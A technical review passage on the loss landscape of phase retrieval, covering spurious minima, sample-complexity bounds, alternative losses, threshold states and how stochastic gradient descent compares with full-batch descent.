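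Chen and colleagues prove their result for n ≥ C·d log¹³ n. The thirteenth power comes more from the proof technique than from the problem. At n = 5,120, log¹³ n is already above 10¹², but ten samples per dimension were enough in the simulations. The iteration count is much more informative. General theorems about escaping saddles, applied to the landscape of Sun and colleagues, give a bound of order d³ steps for gradient descent with added perturbations. This bound accounts for the worst curvature anywhere in the landscape, which is of order d, although the actual descent never passes through regions with that curvature.

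### One large projection

Sun and colleagues conjectured that d log d samples, or even a constant times d, would be enough to eliminate spurious minima from the landscape. *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved the d log d version for the plain squared loss. The proof also shows which part of the landscape requires the log d factor.

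Far from the signal, they use the fact that the derivative along θ itself must vanish at a critical point. Write θ as a length r times a unit vector v with overlap q. Let A be the average of (xᵢ·v)⁴ over the samples, B the average of (xᵢ·v)²yᵢ², and K the average of yᵢ⁴. A vanishing derivative along θ means r² = B/A, and the curvature towards the signal is then

12r²B − 4K = 12B²/A − 4K.

With unlimited data, A and K are 3 and B is 1 + 2q², so the curvature is 4(1 + 2q²)² − 12, which is negative for |q| below 0.605. With a constant times d samples, A can be far above 3 for some directions v, but it is not far below 3 for any. B can exceed its average by at most a small multiple of √A plus a small constant, so a large A cannot turn the curvature positive. For |q| above 0.5, Cai and colleagues show that there are no critical points outside a small neighbourhood of the signal, again with a constant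 times d samples. Only the last step, strong convexity inside that neighbourhood, requires n of order d log d.

The logarithm comes from the largest true projection, which grows like √(2 log n). The squared loss raises projections to the fourth power, so its curvature weights, 12ŷ² − 4y², still contain their squares. Let k be the sample with the largest |yₖ|. At the signal its weight is 8yₖ², which is positive. Now move θ away from θ* along xₖ until ŷₖ = 0. Since xₖ has length about √d, this takes a distance of only |yₖ|/√d, but the weight drops to −4yₖ². Along xₖ, the sample then contributes −4yₖ²d/n = −4yₖ²/α to the curvature, and all the other samples together contribute about 8. The total is roughly

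8 − 4yₖ²/α ≈ 8 − 8 (log n)/α.

At α = 5 and d = 10,000, the largest yₖ² is typically near 18, so the curvature is about −6 at a distance of 0.04 from the signal. The curvature stays positive as d grows only if α grows like log n.

Liu, Wang and Wu (2023), in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples*, used this construction to prove that if n is at least d but grows more slowly than d log d, the most negative curvature near the signal tends to minus infinity. They also prove that almost every point fixed in advance near the signal has negative curvature once d is large enough, but the required dimension can be enormous. For α = 2 and a point whose component perpendicular to the signal has length 0.1, they estimate it as 0.5·e^(200C), where C is an unspecified constant. Specially chosen points can have negative curvature at much smaller d. In a numerical search at α = 5,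 they found such points within 0.1 of the signal for d above about 10,000.

Gradient descent does not need convexity if the downhill direction points sufficiently towards the signal, and the analysis of Wirtinger flow relies on this. Liu and colleagues show that this weaker property holds outside a shrinking ball around the signal whenever n/d tends to infinity, however slowly. It fails at some points within about √((log n)/d) of the signal when n grows more slowly than d log d. To find such a point, they move θ further along xₖ, until ŷₖ = −yₖ/2. The loss on sample k is also zero at ŷₖ = −yₖ, so gradient descent on this sample now moves θ further from the signal.

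The paper does not prove that any of these points is a spurious minimum. Even if one were, its overlap would tend to 1 as d grows, so it would count as strong recovery. The logarithm therefore limits what one can prove about exact convergence on the plain loss, but it cannot explain why descent at low α ends with a small overlap.

### Changing the loss

If a few large projections cause the difficulty, a loss that grows more slowly should remove it. Jian-Feng Cai, Meng Huang, Dong Li and Yang Wang proved this for two families of losses. *The global landscape of phase retrieval II* (2021) divides the squared loss by a quadratic expression, and *The global landscape of phase retrieval I* (2021) compares smoothed absolute values instead of squares. In the table, β, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants.

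| Loss on one sample | Origin |
|---|---|
| (ŷ² − y²)² / y² | quotient |
| (ŷ² − y²)² / (β‖θ‖² + y²) | quotient |
| (ŷ² − y²)² / (‖θ‖² + β₁ŷ² + β₂y²) | quotient |
| (√(β‖θ‖² + ŷ²) − √(β‖θ‖² + y²))² | smoothed absolute value |
| (√(β‖θ‖² + ŷ² + y²) − √(β‖θ‖² + 2y²))² | smoothed absolute value |

With a constant times d samples, each of these losses has no spurious minima with high probability. Another paper by the same group proves this for a different smoothed version, which replaces the kink of |ŷ| near zero with a parabola.

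The proof for the first loss in the table is short. Dividing by y² changes the curvature weight to 12ŷ²/y² − 4, which is never below −4, so no single sample can produce a large negative curvature. At the signal every weight is 8, and the loss is strongly convex around it without any logarithm. Away from the signal, let θ = rv again. The derivative along θ vanishes when r² equals the average of (xᵢ·v)² divided by the average of (xᵢ·v)⁴/yᵢ². The first average is close to 1. The second has infinite expected value unless v is parallel to the signal, because samples with yᵢ near zero contribute very large terms. These heavy tails help the proof because they can only move the critical points closer to the origin. With a constant times d samples, the second average exceeds 100 for all v that are not nearly parallel to the signal, so any critical point in such a direction must have r² below about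 1/50. The curvature towards the signal there is at most about 12/50 − 4, which is negative.

The second loss in the table equals the normalised loss with a = β when θ has length one. But the theorem of Cai and colleagues covers the full space, where θ can have any length, and a critical point on the sphere need not be a critical point in the full space. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to the landscape on the sphere, which Bonnaire and colleagues and Maillard and colleagues study.

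These theorems also don't specify the constant, which depends on β and could be 5 or 5,000. They show that the spurious minima are gone at some finite α, but they cannot locate the transition between failure and success; later work on the normalised loss estimated the trivialisation threshold numerically. The absence of spurious minima is also only a sufficient condition. Gradient descent from a random start should succeed without them, but it may succeed even when they are present. Cai and colleagues report that gradient descent on their smoothed losses, from random starts, succeeded more often and converged faster than leading algorithms with spectral starts. The theorem makes this plausible only for α above its unknown constant.

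### Adding columns to the unknown

Another remedy keeps the squared loss and enlarges the space of estimates. It replaces the vector θ with a matrix V with d rows and r columns, and fits the sum of r squared projections, ‖Vᵀxᵢ‖², to the label yᵢ². The signal still fits perfectly, for example as one column with the others zero. The extra columns give the descent more directions to move in, so a point that is a minimum for r = 1 may become a saddle, but the algorithm has to store and update r times as many numbers.

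A. D. McRae proved that about log d columns are enough to remove all spurious minima when n is a constant times d. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval*, explain the argument and extend it to more realistic measurements. Suppose V is a critical point without negative curvature, and let eᵢ = ‖Vᵀxᵢ‖² − yᵢ² be its misfit on sample i. Let u be the part of θ* perpendicular to all the columns of V. One can try adding u to each column in turn. None of these r changes has negative curvature, and adding up the r conditions and using the vanishing gradient gives

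Σᵢ eᵢ² ≤ (2/(r + 2)) Σᵢ yᵢ² (xᵢ·u)².

The right side shrinks as r grows. Divided by n, the sum on the right is at most λ‖u‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ. This is the matrix M that Wirtinger flow uses for its spectral start. For the left side, one needs a stability property of the measurements: the average of eᵢ² must be at least c·D², where D is the distance between the matrices VVᵀ and θ*θ*ᵀ and c is a positive constant. Since ‖u‖ is at most D, the two bounds together give

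c·D² ≤ 2λD²/(r + 2).

If r + 2 is greater than 2λ/c, this is possible only for D = 0, so V has recovered the signal.

The logarithmic factor now applies to the number of columns, r, instead of the number of samples. At fixed α, the largest label raises λ to order log n, as it did in the spectral start, and r has to grow with λ. The argument does not cover the ordinary problem with one column, because the condition is r > 1 even with unlimited Gaussian data, where λ = 3 and c = 2.

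Cai and colleagues apply the same argument to coded diffraction patterns, a model of an optical experiment. A mask with random entries modifies the signal, and a detector records the intensities of the masked signal's Fourier transform. Each mask yields d measurements that depend on one another, so the usual tools for independent samples do not apply, and the main work in the paper is proving the stability property without them. With about log d masks, the property holds with c of order 1/log⁴ d. Since λ is at most of order log d, the loss over matrices with about log⁵ d columns has no spurious minima.

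This is the first guarantee of its kind for coded diffraction patterns, but it is far from practical use. Ignoring constants, log⁵(2d) falls below d only when d exceeds about half a million. At smaller d, V would be as large as the d × d matrix that convex methods use, so the saving would disappear. Cai and colleagues leave open whether one column is enough, as it is for Gaussian measurements with d log d samples. Their result also does not bound the number of steps.

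### When the loss has kinks

The proofs for smooth losses start from a benign average landscape and show that enough data preserves it. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, show that this can fail when the loss is not smooth. They study |ŷ² − y²|, which researchers use because it is less sensitive to outliers than the squared loss. Its average has the same kind of landscape as that of the squared loss, with minima at ±θ*, a maximum at the origin and a sphere of saddles perpendicular to the signal, though the sphere's radius is 0.44 for this loss. Yet for any fixed d ≥ 4, the probability that the loss on n samples has a spurious minimum stays above 0.136 as n tends to infinity.

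The one-dimensional function −t² + c|t|, where c is the average of n independent standard Gaussians, shows how more data can fail to remove a local minimum. Its expected value is −t², which has a maximum at zero. But for every n, c is positive with probability one half, and the function then has a sharp local minimum at zero. More data makes c smaller and the minimum shallower, but no less likely. With a smooth loss, a small random slope would only shift the critical point slightly.

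In phase retrieval, each sample's loss has a kink wherever ŷᵢ equals yᵢ or −yᵢ. Choosing d samples and a sign for each gives d linear equations, whose solution is a point where d kinks meet. If the signs are mixed, this point is not the signal. It is a sharp minimum if the kinks are strong enough to outweigh the combined gradient of all the other samples. Wang and colleagues look for such points close to the sphere of saddles, where the average gradient is small. There are about nᵈ sets of d samples. The candidate point lies within about 1/√n of the sphere of saddles, in the two directions that matter, with probability of order 1/n. The gradient of the other samples has random components of size √n in d directions, so the kinks outweigh it with probability of order n^(−d/2). Multiplying the number of sets by these two probabilities gives an expected number of minima of order n^(d/2 − 1),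 at least for the family they count. A large expected number could come from rare data sets with very many minima, so they also bound the second moment, which gives the probability of 0.136.

Wang and colleagues had suspected the result for several years. In 2026 they used ChatGPT to test it numerically and draft much of the proof. In their experiments with d = 4 and 12 to 64 samples, more than half of the data sets had a spurious minimum. The theorem applies when d is fixed and n grows, so it does not determine what happens at fixed α. Another group has proved that smoothing the kinks by a small fixed amount removes the spurious minima.

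The spurious minima did not prevent recovery in practice. Wang and colleagues ran a subgradient method, the counterpart of gradient descent for losses with kinks, and added a small random push at each step. At d = 100, they started it at various distances from the sphere of saddles, close to where the theorem places the spurious minima. The recovery rate rose sharply near α = 4, and the starting distance made little difference.

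## 2019–2020: gradient descent succeeds while bad minima remain

Spurious minima do not always stop gradient descent. Finding out how many it can tolerate requires a problem simple enough to calculate both where descent starts to work and where the spurious minima disappear. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) calculated both thresholds for the spiked matrix–tensor model and found them well apart. The explanation they and others gave for this gap became the basis for a theory of phase retrieval a year later.

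### Two thresholds in the matrix–tensor model

The signal θ* is the same as before, but there are no input vectors. The data are a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor, which is a table with three indices instead of two:

Yᵢⱼ = √d θ*ᵢθ*ⱼ + Gaussian noise of variance Δ₂,

Tᵢⱼₖ = √(2d) θ*ᵢθ*ⱼθ*ₖ + Gaussian noise of variance Δ₃.

The control parameter is the signal strength 1/Δ₂ of the matrix, not a sample ratio. Maximum likelihood gives a loss that, divided by d and up to a constant, equals −f(q) plus a random part, where

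f(q) = q²/(2Δ₂) + q³/(3Δ₃).

The random part is a Gaussian function on the sphere. Its values at θ and θ′ have covariance f(θ·θ′)/d, so the same function f describes both the pull towards the signal and the roughness of the landscape. Near the equator, the matrix term pulls towards the signal roughly as it does in phase retrieval. The tensor term is cubic in q, so its pull there is negligible, but its noise still makes the landscape rough.

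Sarao Mannelli and colleagues located the spurious minima using the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of critical points with chosen properties. At low signal strength, the expected number of minima with little or no overlap with the signal grows exponentially with d. Above a signal strength called the trivialisation threshold, only minima close to the signal remain. Preliminary results suggested that using the typical number instead of the expected number would lead to the same conclusions.

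For gradient flow, they solved the equations of motion for infinite d. These equations use correlation and response functions like those of Chen and Shen. An overlap of exactly zero never changes, so they started from an overlap of 10⁻¹⁰ and measured how long it took to reach half its final value. They then extrapolated to the signal strength at which this time becomes infinite. Starting from smaller overlaps, down to 10⁻⁴², only lengthened the delay.

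| Signal strength 1/Δ₂ required | Δ₃ = 1 | Δ₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing on the same loss | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Gradient flow, numerical extrapolation | 1.97 | 1.35 |
| Gradient flow, formula derived below | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| No spurious minima | 2.57 | 1.57 |

At Δ₃ = 1, gradient flow therefore finds the signal for strengths between about 2 and 2.57, even though exponentially many spurious minima exist. The descent already slows down considerably above the trivialisation threshold of 2.57, shows no special change in speed at the threshold, and takes a diverging amount of time only well below it.

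The table also shows that gradient flow needs a stronger matrix signal when the tensor noise falls from Δ₃ = 4 to Δ₃ = 1, even though the data become more informative. The loss weights the tensor in proportion to 1/Δ₃, so less noise gives the tensor more weight. Near the equator, the tensor makes the loss rougher without usefully pulling gradient flow toward the signal.

### Why the highest minima lose stability first

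The formula for gradient flow comes from Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*. They looked at the Hessian at critical points with overlap 0, which has the form

√f″(1) · (W + t·I − s·uuᵀ), with s = f″(0)/√f″(1).

W is a matrix of Gaussian noise with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, u is the direction of the signal, and t depends on the loss at the critical point. Apart from the shift by t, this is the toy model of the BBP transition with σ = 1.

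Without the term in s, the lowest eigenvalue is proportional to t − 2, so a critical point is a minimum only if t is at least 2. For the most numerous critical points at each level of the loss, t falls as the loss rises. The highest minima therefore have t = 2, which makes them marginally stable. These minima are called threshold states, and their loss is called the threshold energy. Critical points above this level have a number of downhill directions proportional to d, so gradient descent does not stay near them for long.

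Threshold states are also the most numerous minima, and they are the widest because their curvature is the smallest. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues therefore expected them to have the largest basins of attraction and to trap gradient descent from a random start.

As in the toy model, an eigenvalue leaves the bulk when s exceeds 1. Up to the common factor, its value here is t − s − 1/s. At a threshold state this equals −(s − 1)²/s, which is negative as soon as the eigenvalue leaves the bulk, so the minimum becomes a saddle with one downhill direction, towards the signal. At a lower minimum the outlier also appears at s = 1, but it is positive at first. With t = 2.02, for example, the minimum stays stable until s reaches 1.15, which corresponds to a signal strength of 2.42 at Δ₃ = 1. The lowest minima are the last to disappear, and the landscape is trivial only once they are gone.

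Setting s = 1 gives the threshold for gradient flow:

1/Δ₂ = (1 + √(1 + 8/Δ₃))/2.

The bad minima that remain above this threshold rarely trap gradient descent, because a random start almost never lies in one of their basins. Sarao Mannelli and Zdeborová (2020), in *Thresholds of descending algorithms in inference problems*, describe the threshold saddles as a shield because the descent reaches them first and follows their downhill direction to the signal before it can fall into a deeper bad minimum.

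The equations of motion give the same threshold without any reference to the Hessian. Near the threshold states, a small overlap obeys

dq/dt = (−μ + f″(0) + √f″(1)) q.

The first term keeps θ on the sphere, with μ = 2√f″(1) at long times. The second is the direct pull of the signal. The third comes from the response of the random landscape to the recent motion of θ. Together they give a growth rate of f″(0) − √f″(1), which changes sign exactly at s = 1.

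At Δ₃ = 1, the rate is −0.07 for a signal strength of 1.9, 0.23 for 2.3 and 0.53 for 2.7. Consistent with these rates, the loss in the numerical solutions levels off at the threshold energy and stays there at 1.9. At 2.3 and 2.7, it stays close to that level for a while and then drops to the minimum near the signal.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call the formula a mathematical conjecture because both derivations use physicists' methods, but the evidence for it is strong. Two different calculations agree, the numerical thresholds lie within 2% of the formula, and direct simulations at d = 65,535 agree well with the equations of motion.

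### The plateau in phase retrieval

In the 2020 paper on phase retrieval, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues looked for the same sequence of events in a problem with inputs and labels. They ran gradient descent on the plain squared loss from random starts at d = 16,384:

- At α = 6, the loss levels off well above zero and the descent fails.
- At α = 12, the loss stays near a plateau for a long time, after which some runs find the signal and others do not.
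- At α = 18 and α = 24, the loss drops to zero quickly.

To check whether the plateau belongs to threshold states, they estimated the threshold energy by shuffling the labels, so that each input carries another sample's label. This removes the signal, and they take the value where the loss settles after a long time as the threshold energy. With the true labels, the loss approaches the same value, then either stays there or falls.

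Shuffling works because of the symmetry between θ* and −θ*. As long as θ is perpendicular to θ*, the projections of the inputs onto θ depend only on input components that are independent of the labels, so the true labels affect θ just as shuffled labels would. In a model without this symmetry, such as linear regression, gradient descent would immediately leave the equator, and shuffled labels would not reproduce its path.

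They also followed the eigenvalues of the Hessian during a successful run at d = 2,048 and α = 10. For most of the run, the small eigenvalues move together as a bulk. At about step 1,210, when the loss crosses the threshold energy, one eigenvalue separates from the lower edge of the bulk, and the descent then goes to the signal. In *Supplementary Material of Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) repeated the run with the same inputs and starting point but shuffled labels. The two eigenvalue distributions look alike at steps 1, 453 and 906, but by step 1,208 only the run with true labels has an outlier. The shuffled run keeps approaching a state whose lowest eigenvalues lie at zero.

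A further experiment computed the Hessian at the moment of crossing for d between 512 and 8,192. Below a certain α, the lowest two eigenvalues are almost equal and neither eigenvector overlaps much with the signal. Above it, the gap between the eigenvalues grows roughly linearly with α, and the lowest eigenvector overlaps strongly with the signal. The overlap varies most from run to run at the α where this change occurs, as one would expect at a phase transition. This α also shifts with d, so the experiment cannot give its value for infinite d.

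### The Hessian for a given label law

To predict that value, one needs the lower edge of the bulk and the position of the outlier. Both follow from the label law.

At a point θ with q = 0, each input splits into its component ŷᵢ along θ, its component yᵢ along θ*, and a remainder uᵢ. The curvature weight wᵢ depends only on ŷᵢ and yᵢ, so the entries of uᵢ are standard Gaussians independent of wᵢ. This is exact for a θ fixed in advance, but it is an assumption for a θ that descent has reached using the same data.

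Leaving out θ* for the moment, the Hessian is A − μ, where

A = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ.

Let z be a number below all eigenvalues aₖ of A, and let g be the average of 1/(aₖ − z). Multiplying A − z by its inverse gives the identity matrix, and taking the trace gives

d = Σᵢ (wᵢ/n) uᵢᵀ(A − z)⁻¹uᵢ − z·d·g.

Without sample i, the matrix A would be independent of uᵢ, and the quadratic form uᵢᵀ(A − z)⁻¹uᵢ would be close to d·g. Putting the sample back divides this by 1 + wᵢg/α. With λ = α/g, each term of the sum becomes wᵢ/(λ + wᵢ), and the equation turns into

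z = λ (E[w/(λ + w)] − 1/α),

where E is an average over the label law.

When z is far below the bulk, λ is very large. As z rises, λ falls, until the right side reaches its maximum. No larger z can satisfy the equation outside the bulk, so the maximum is the lower edge. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for it:

E[(w/(λ + w))²] = 1/α.

If every weight is 1, this gives λ = √α − 1 and an edge at (1 − 1/√α)², the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

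Now include the direction θ*. It has a diagonal entry, the average of wᵢyᵢ², and it is coupled to the other directions through the vector b = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢuᵢ. A number z below the bulk is an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix when

z = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ² − bᵀ(A − z)⁻¹b.

The coupling lowers the eigenvalue. Removing one sample at a time, as before, simplifies the right side to

z = λ E[w y²/(λ + w)].

An outlier must satisfy both expressions for z. Equating them gives the outlier equation

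E[w(1 − y²)/(λ + w)] = 1/α,

with a λ larger than its value at the edge.

If the weights were independent of y, the left side would be zero, because y² averages 1, and no amount of data would produce an outlier. An eigenvalue below the bulk requires samples with large y² to have low weights. For the squared loss, w = 12ŷ² − 4y², so these samples do tend to have low weights at a random start, where ŷ and y are nearly independent. But if the estimate fits the labels well, ŷ² is close to y² and w is close to 8y², which increases with y². Fitting the labels without finding the signal can therefore remove the negative dependence of w on y² that makes the signal visible in the Hessian.

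Sarao Mannelli and colleagues obtained the two expressions for z from Lu and Li's theorem on spectral estimates, using minus the curvature weight, up to a constant, as the preprocessing function. This goes beyond the theorem's stated conditions, which require a bounded, non-negative function. At a random start the theorem would fail, since the squared loss's curvature weights have no lower bound. The problem is less serious at a minimum, where no sample can have a weight below −λ, with λ taken at z = μ, because such a sample would create a negative eigenvalue by itself.

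### Three equations for the critical sample ratio

The last ingredient is marginal stability. At a threshold state, the bulk of the Hessian begins at zero, so the edge of A lies at μ. The critical α is the one at which the outlier also sits at this edge, just about to leave it. For a given label law, three equations then determine the three unknowns α, λ and μ:

1/α = E[(w/(λ + w))²],

μ = λ E[w y²/(λ + w)],

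μ = E[ŷ ℓ′(ŷ, y)].

The first puts λ at the edge of the bulk, the second puts an outlier eigenvalue of the Hessian at zero, and the third defines μ. As in the matrix–tensor model, the bulk starts at zero, so an outlier is negative as soon as it separates from the bulk. Threshold states should therefore become saddles at this α, each with one direction leading towards the signal.

To find the label law at the threshold states, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. They treated the loss as the energy of a physical system and lowered the temperature to zero. To average over data sets, they considered many copies of the system with the same data and made an assumption about the overlap, or similarity, between copies. In the one-step version of this assumption, the copies fall into clusters, with one overlap inside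 a cluster and another between clusters.

Normally this calculation describes the lowest minima of the loss. One of its parameters selects the height of the minima, however, and they set it so that the Hessian has no gap above zero, with no overlap with the signal. For these minima, the method supplies the threshold energy and the label law. In the law, y is a standard Gaussian, and for a given y the density of ŷ is proportional to

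exp(−ŷ²/2 − zV(ŷ, y)/2).

Here z is the parameter that selects the height and V is a smoothed version of the loss on one sample. The first term alone would give a random estimate, and the second favours predictions that fit the label.

They compared the results with 1,000 runs on shuffled labels at d = 2,048. The predicted threshold energy is close to the measured plateau over a range of α, with a small visible difference, and the moments of the label law agree well up to the fourth order. The difference may come partly from the finite dimension and partly from the one-step assumption, which is only approximate here. Later work on counting minima gave more precise predictions of the label law.

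With this law, the three equations give a critical sample ratio α of about 13.8, which does not grow with the dimension d. The proofs then available for random starts required α to grow with a power of log d. If the theory is right, the logarithmic factors are artifacts of the proofs, and gradient descent needs only a constant number of samples per dimension.

### Predicted at 13.8, observed earlier

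The simulations did not confirm the predicted value of α. In the June 2020 preprint, most runs recovered the signal before α reached about 7, roughly half the prediction. The version published in December used much smaller steps, and this figure rose to about 11. In both versions, a run stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻⁸ or after 1,500 log₂ d steps.

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
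| Step size | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Dimensions | 32 to 8,192 | 64 to 4,096 |
| Runs at the smallest d | 125,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs at the largest d | 500 | 10,000 |
| Most runs succeed before | α ≈ 7 | α ≈ 11 |

The theory describes gradient flow, so the smaller step is the fairer test. In the supplement, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues show that for d = 1,024 the success curve keeps shifting as the step size shrinks to 0.0002, and that smaller steps don't change it further. Some of the early successes in the preprint were therefore caused by large steps.

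The limit on the number of steps complicates the comparison. At d = 1,024, the limit is 15,000 steps, or 90 units of gradient-flow time with the larger step size but only 3 with the smaller one. Some of the shift from 7 to 11 may come from slow runs that would have succeeded with more time.

Either way, a gap remains, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues write that its cause is unclear to them. In the preprint, they take the early successes as further support for a constant threshold. In the published paper, they are more cautious. They report no failures above 13.8 for any d larger than 64, but acknowledge that the curves are compatible with either a finite threshold or one that grows like log d. Strong finite-size effects make the two hard to tell apart at the sizes they simulated.

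In the run that best illustrates the mechanism, an outlier eigenvalue appeared and gradient descent escaped at α = 10, even though the theory says that threshold states are still stable there. A referee of the paper by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues noticed that the lowest eigenvalues in this run look clearly negative when the loss crosses the threshold energy, so the estimate had the same loss as the threshold states but was not at a minimum. The referee suspected that another mechanism might be at work, at least in these experiments. Comparing the loss with the threshold energy cannot exclude this, because points with the same loss can have very different Hessians.

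### Urbani's objections

Pierfrancesco Urbani, who co-wrote both *Passed & Spurious* and the phase retrieval paper, later argued in *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) that the mechanism is special to the matrix–tensor model. He objects to its assumptions that all attractors of the descent become unstable towards the signal at the same signal strength, and that the signal is then the only attractor left. Urbani calls the matrix–tensor model a "(pathological) exception" because it meets both conditions, and names phase retrieval as a more realistic problem that violates them.

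The formulas for the two Hessians support the objection about simultaneous instability. In the matrix–tensor model, s depends only on the two noise levels, so every critical point with zero overlap develops its outlier at the same signal strength. In phase retrieval, the outlier equation also depends on the label law. Minima with different label laws can therefore lose stability at different values of α, and descent may escape some of them while still getting trapped in others. The value 13.8 applies only to the label law that the replica calculation gives for threshold states. If typical runs reach states with a different law, 13.8 may be the wrong value even if the equations are correct.

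The simulations do not settle this. In the supplement, the final overlaps near the transition form two groups, failures and successes. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the overlap jumps at a single threshold in the limit of large d, but a mixture of attractors with different stability could produce the same two groups. Urbani adds that simulations of phase retrieval have very large finite-size effects. The exact equations of motion for infinite d, which confirmed the threshold in the matrix–tensor model, take too much computation to solve over long times here.

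Urbani also objects to predicting the end of a descent from the landscape alone, relying on *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (2019) by Giampaolo Folena, Silvio Franz and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi. They studied gradient descent on random landscapes that, like the noise in the matrix–tensor model, mix terms of different degrees. They chose starting points by letting the system reach equilibrium at different temperatures. When that temperature was low enough, the descent ended below the threshold energy and kept a memory of its starting point. This did not happen in the pure model, which has terms of only one degree. Urbani concludes that the long-time behaviour can depend entirely on the first part of the descent, which would make a general theory of the recovery threshold hard to construct.

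A uniformly random start corresponds to infinite temperature, so this result does not contradict the threshold in the matrix–tensor model, where theory and numerics agree closely. It is more troubling for phase retrieval. The comparison with shuffled labels suggests that the early descent is the same with or without a signal, but that comparison relies on the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The bulk contains thousands of eigenvalues and looks the same whether or not one direction leads to the signal. Later work traced the gap to this early stage, when the Hessian has a direction towards the signal that disappears as the descent continues.

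## 2021–2026: noisy steps, reused data and starts that know too much

The theory of threshold states describes gradient flow, which uses every sample at every moment and can only lower the loss. Engineers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead. It computes each step from a small part of the data, so a step can raise the loss on the full data set. In *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021) found that noisy versions of gradient descent often recover the signal in phase retrieval at two and a half to three samples per dimension, where full-batch descent mostly fails.

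### Four ways to descend

Mignacco and colleagues use the plain squared loss, up to a constant factor, and keep θ on the sphere. Most of their simulations have d = 1,000 and a step size of 0.01, so one unit of time is 100 steps. They compare four algorithms:

- Full-batch descent computes every step from all n samples.
- Multi-pass minibatch descent includes each sample with probability b and draws a new batch at every step, so each sample returns many times.
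- Persistent minibatch descent also uses a fraction b of the samples on average, but changes the batch gradually. A sample that leaves the batch stays out for an average time τ.
- Langevin dynamics uses all samples and adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate. A temperature T sets the strength of the noise.

With b = 0.5 and τ = 1, the persistent version keeps a sample for 100 steps on average and then leaves it out for another 100. The ordinary version rarely leaves a sample out for more than a few steps in a row. As the step size shrinks, the ordinary version draws so many batches before θ moves noticeably that their gradients average out to the full gradient, and the algorithm becomes gradient flow. The persistent version keeps its noise in this limit. Simulations with step sizes down to 0.0001 confirm both behaviors.

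The clearest comparison is at α = 3. Every run started with an overlap of 0.2 and had its own data set. A run counts as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻⁷ within 1,000 units of time.

| Algorithm | Successful runs at α = 3 |
|---|---|
| Full-batch descent | 9% |
| Minibatch descent, b = 0.5 | 30% |
| Persistent minibatch descent, b = 0.5, τ = 1 | 99% |

In full-batch runs, the overlap stays on long plateaus and then jumps. Persistent runs don't have these plateaus, probably because a minimum of the loss on all samples is generally not a minimum of the loss on half of them, so a trapped run has a nonzero gradient again when the batch changes. At the signal, every sample has zero gradient, so the minibatch noise disappears there without any adjustment. Langevin noise remains, so Mignacco and colleagues set the temperature to zero at time 700.

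Langevin dynamics worked best at an intermediate temperature, and persistent descent at an intermediate batch size, so more noise is not always better. The plateaus return if τ is very short. When τ is long, the overlap hardly improves until the batch has changed, which takes a time of about τ.

Mignacco and colleagues also tried random starts at α = 2.5, with d between 100 and 2,500. The median run of persistent descent recovered the signal, in a time consistent with log d growth. The median full-batch run stayed on a plateau, and its overlap was smaller for larger d. They put the full-batch transition near α = 6 at comparable sizes, citing earlier simulations by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues. These runs suggest that persistent descent has a lower threshold, but they did not vary α systematically to find its value for large d.

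### Following one projection instead of d coordinates

Mignacco and colleagues calculated the path of the descent for infinite d to check that finite d and finite steps do not cause these effects. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which Chen and Shen later applied to spectral starts, and tracked the predicted projection ŷ on one typical sample.

Let v = (ŷ² − y²)²/4 be the loss on one sample, with derivatives v′ and v″ with respect to ŷ. Split the projection into ŷ = h + q·y, where h is the part unrelated to the signal. For full-batch gradient flow, the equations are

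dq/dt = −νq − α⟨y v′⟩,

dh/dt = −v′ − (ν + κ)h + ∫₀ᵗ R(t, s) h(s) ds + χ(t).

The brackets denote averages over the label distribution at time t. The number ν = −α⟨ŷ v′⟩ keeps θ on the sphere, and κ is α⟨v″⟩.

The term −v′ is the sample's own contribution to the gradient, which moves ŷ towards a better fit. The other samples also move θ, in directions nearly perpendicular to this sample's input. Their combined effect is mostly Gaussian noise χ, whose covariance between times t and s is C(t, s) = α⟨v′(t)v′(s)⟩. The rest of their effect is feedback from h. A change in h shifts θ slightly, which changes the other samples' gradients, and these change h. The term κh is the immediate part of this feedback, and the response function R gives the delayed part.

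The d-dimensional path therefore reduces to the functions q, ν and κ, which depend on one time, and C and R, which depend on two. These functions determine the random process h but are themselves averages over it, so Mignacco and colleagues guess them, simulate many paths of h, recompute the averages and repeat until the averages stop changing. For minibatches they add a variable that switches each sample on and off, and for Langevin dynamics they add white noise. The predicted averages agree very well with simulations at d = 1,000, for example at α = 3 from a starting overlap of 0.7.

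The calculation needs a warm start. At q = 0, the average ⟨y v′⟩ vanishes by symmetry, so an overlap of zero never changes, as in the matrix–tensor model. Starting from a tiny overlap and waiting worked in that model but takes too much computation here. Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, write that these equations cannot be used to extrapolate to long times.

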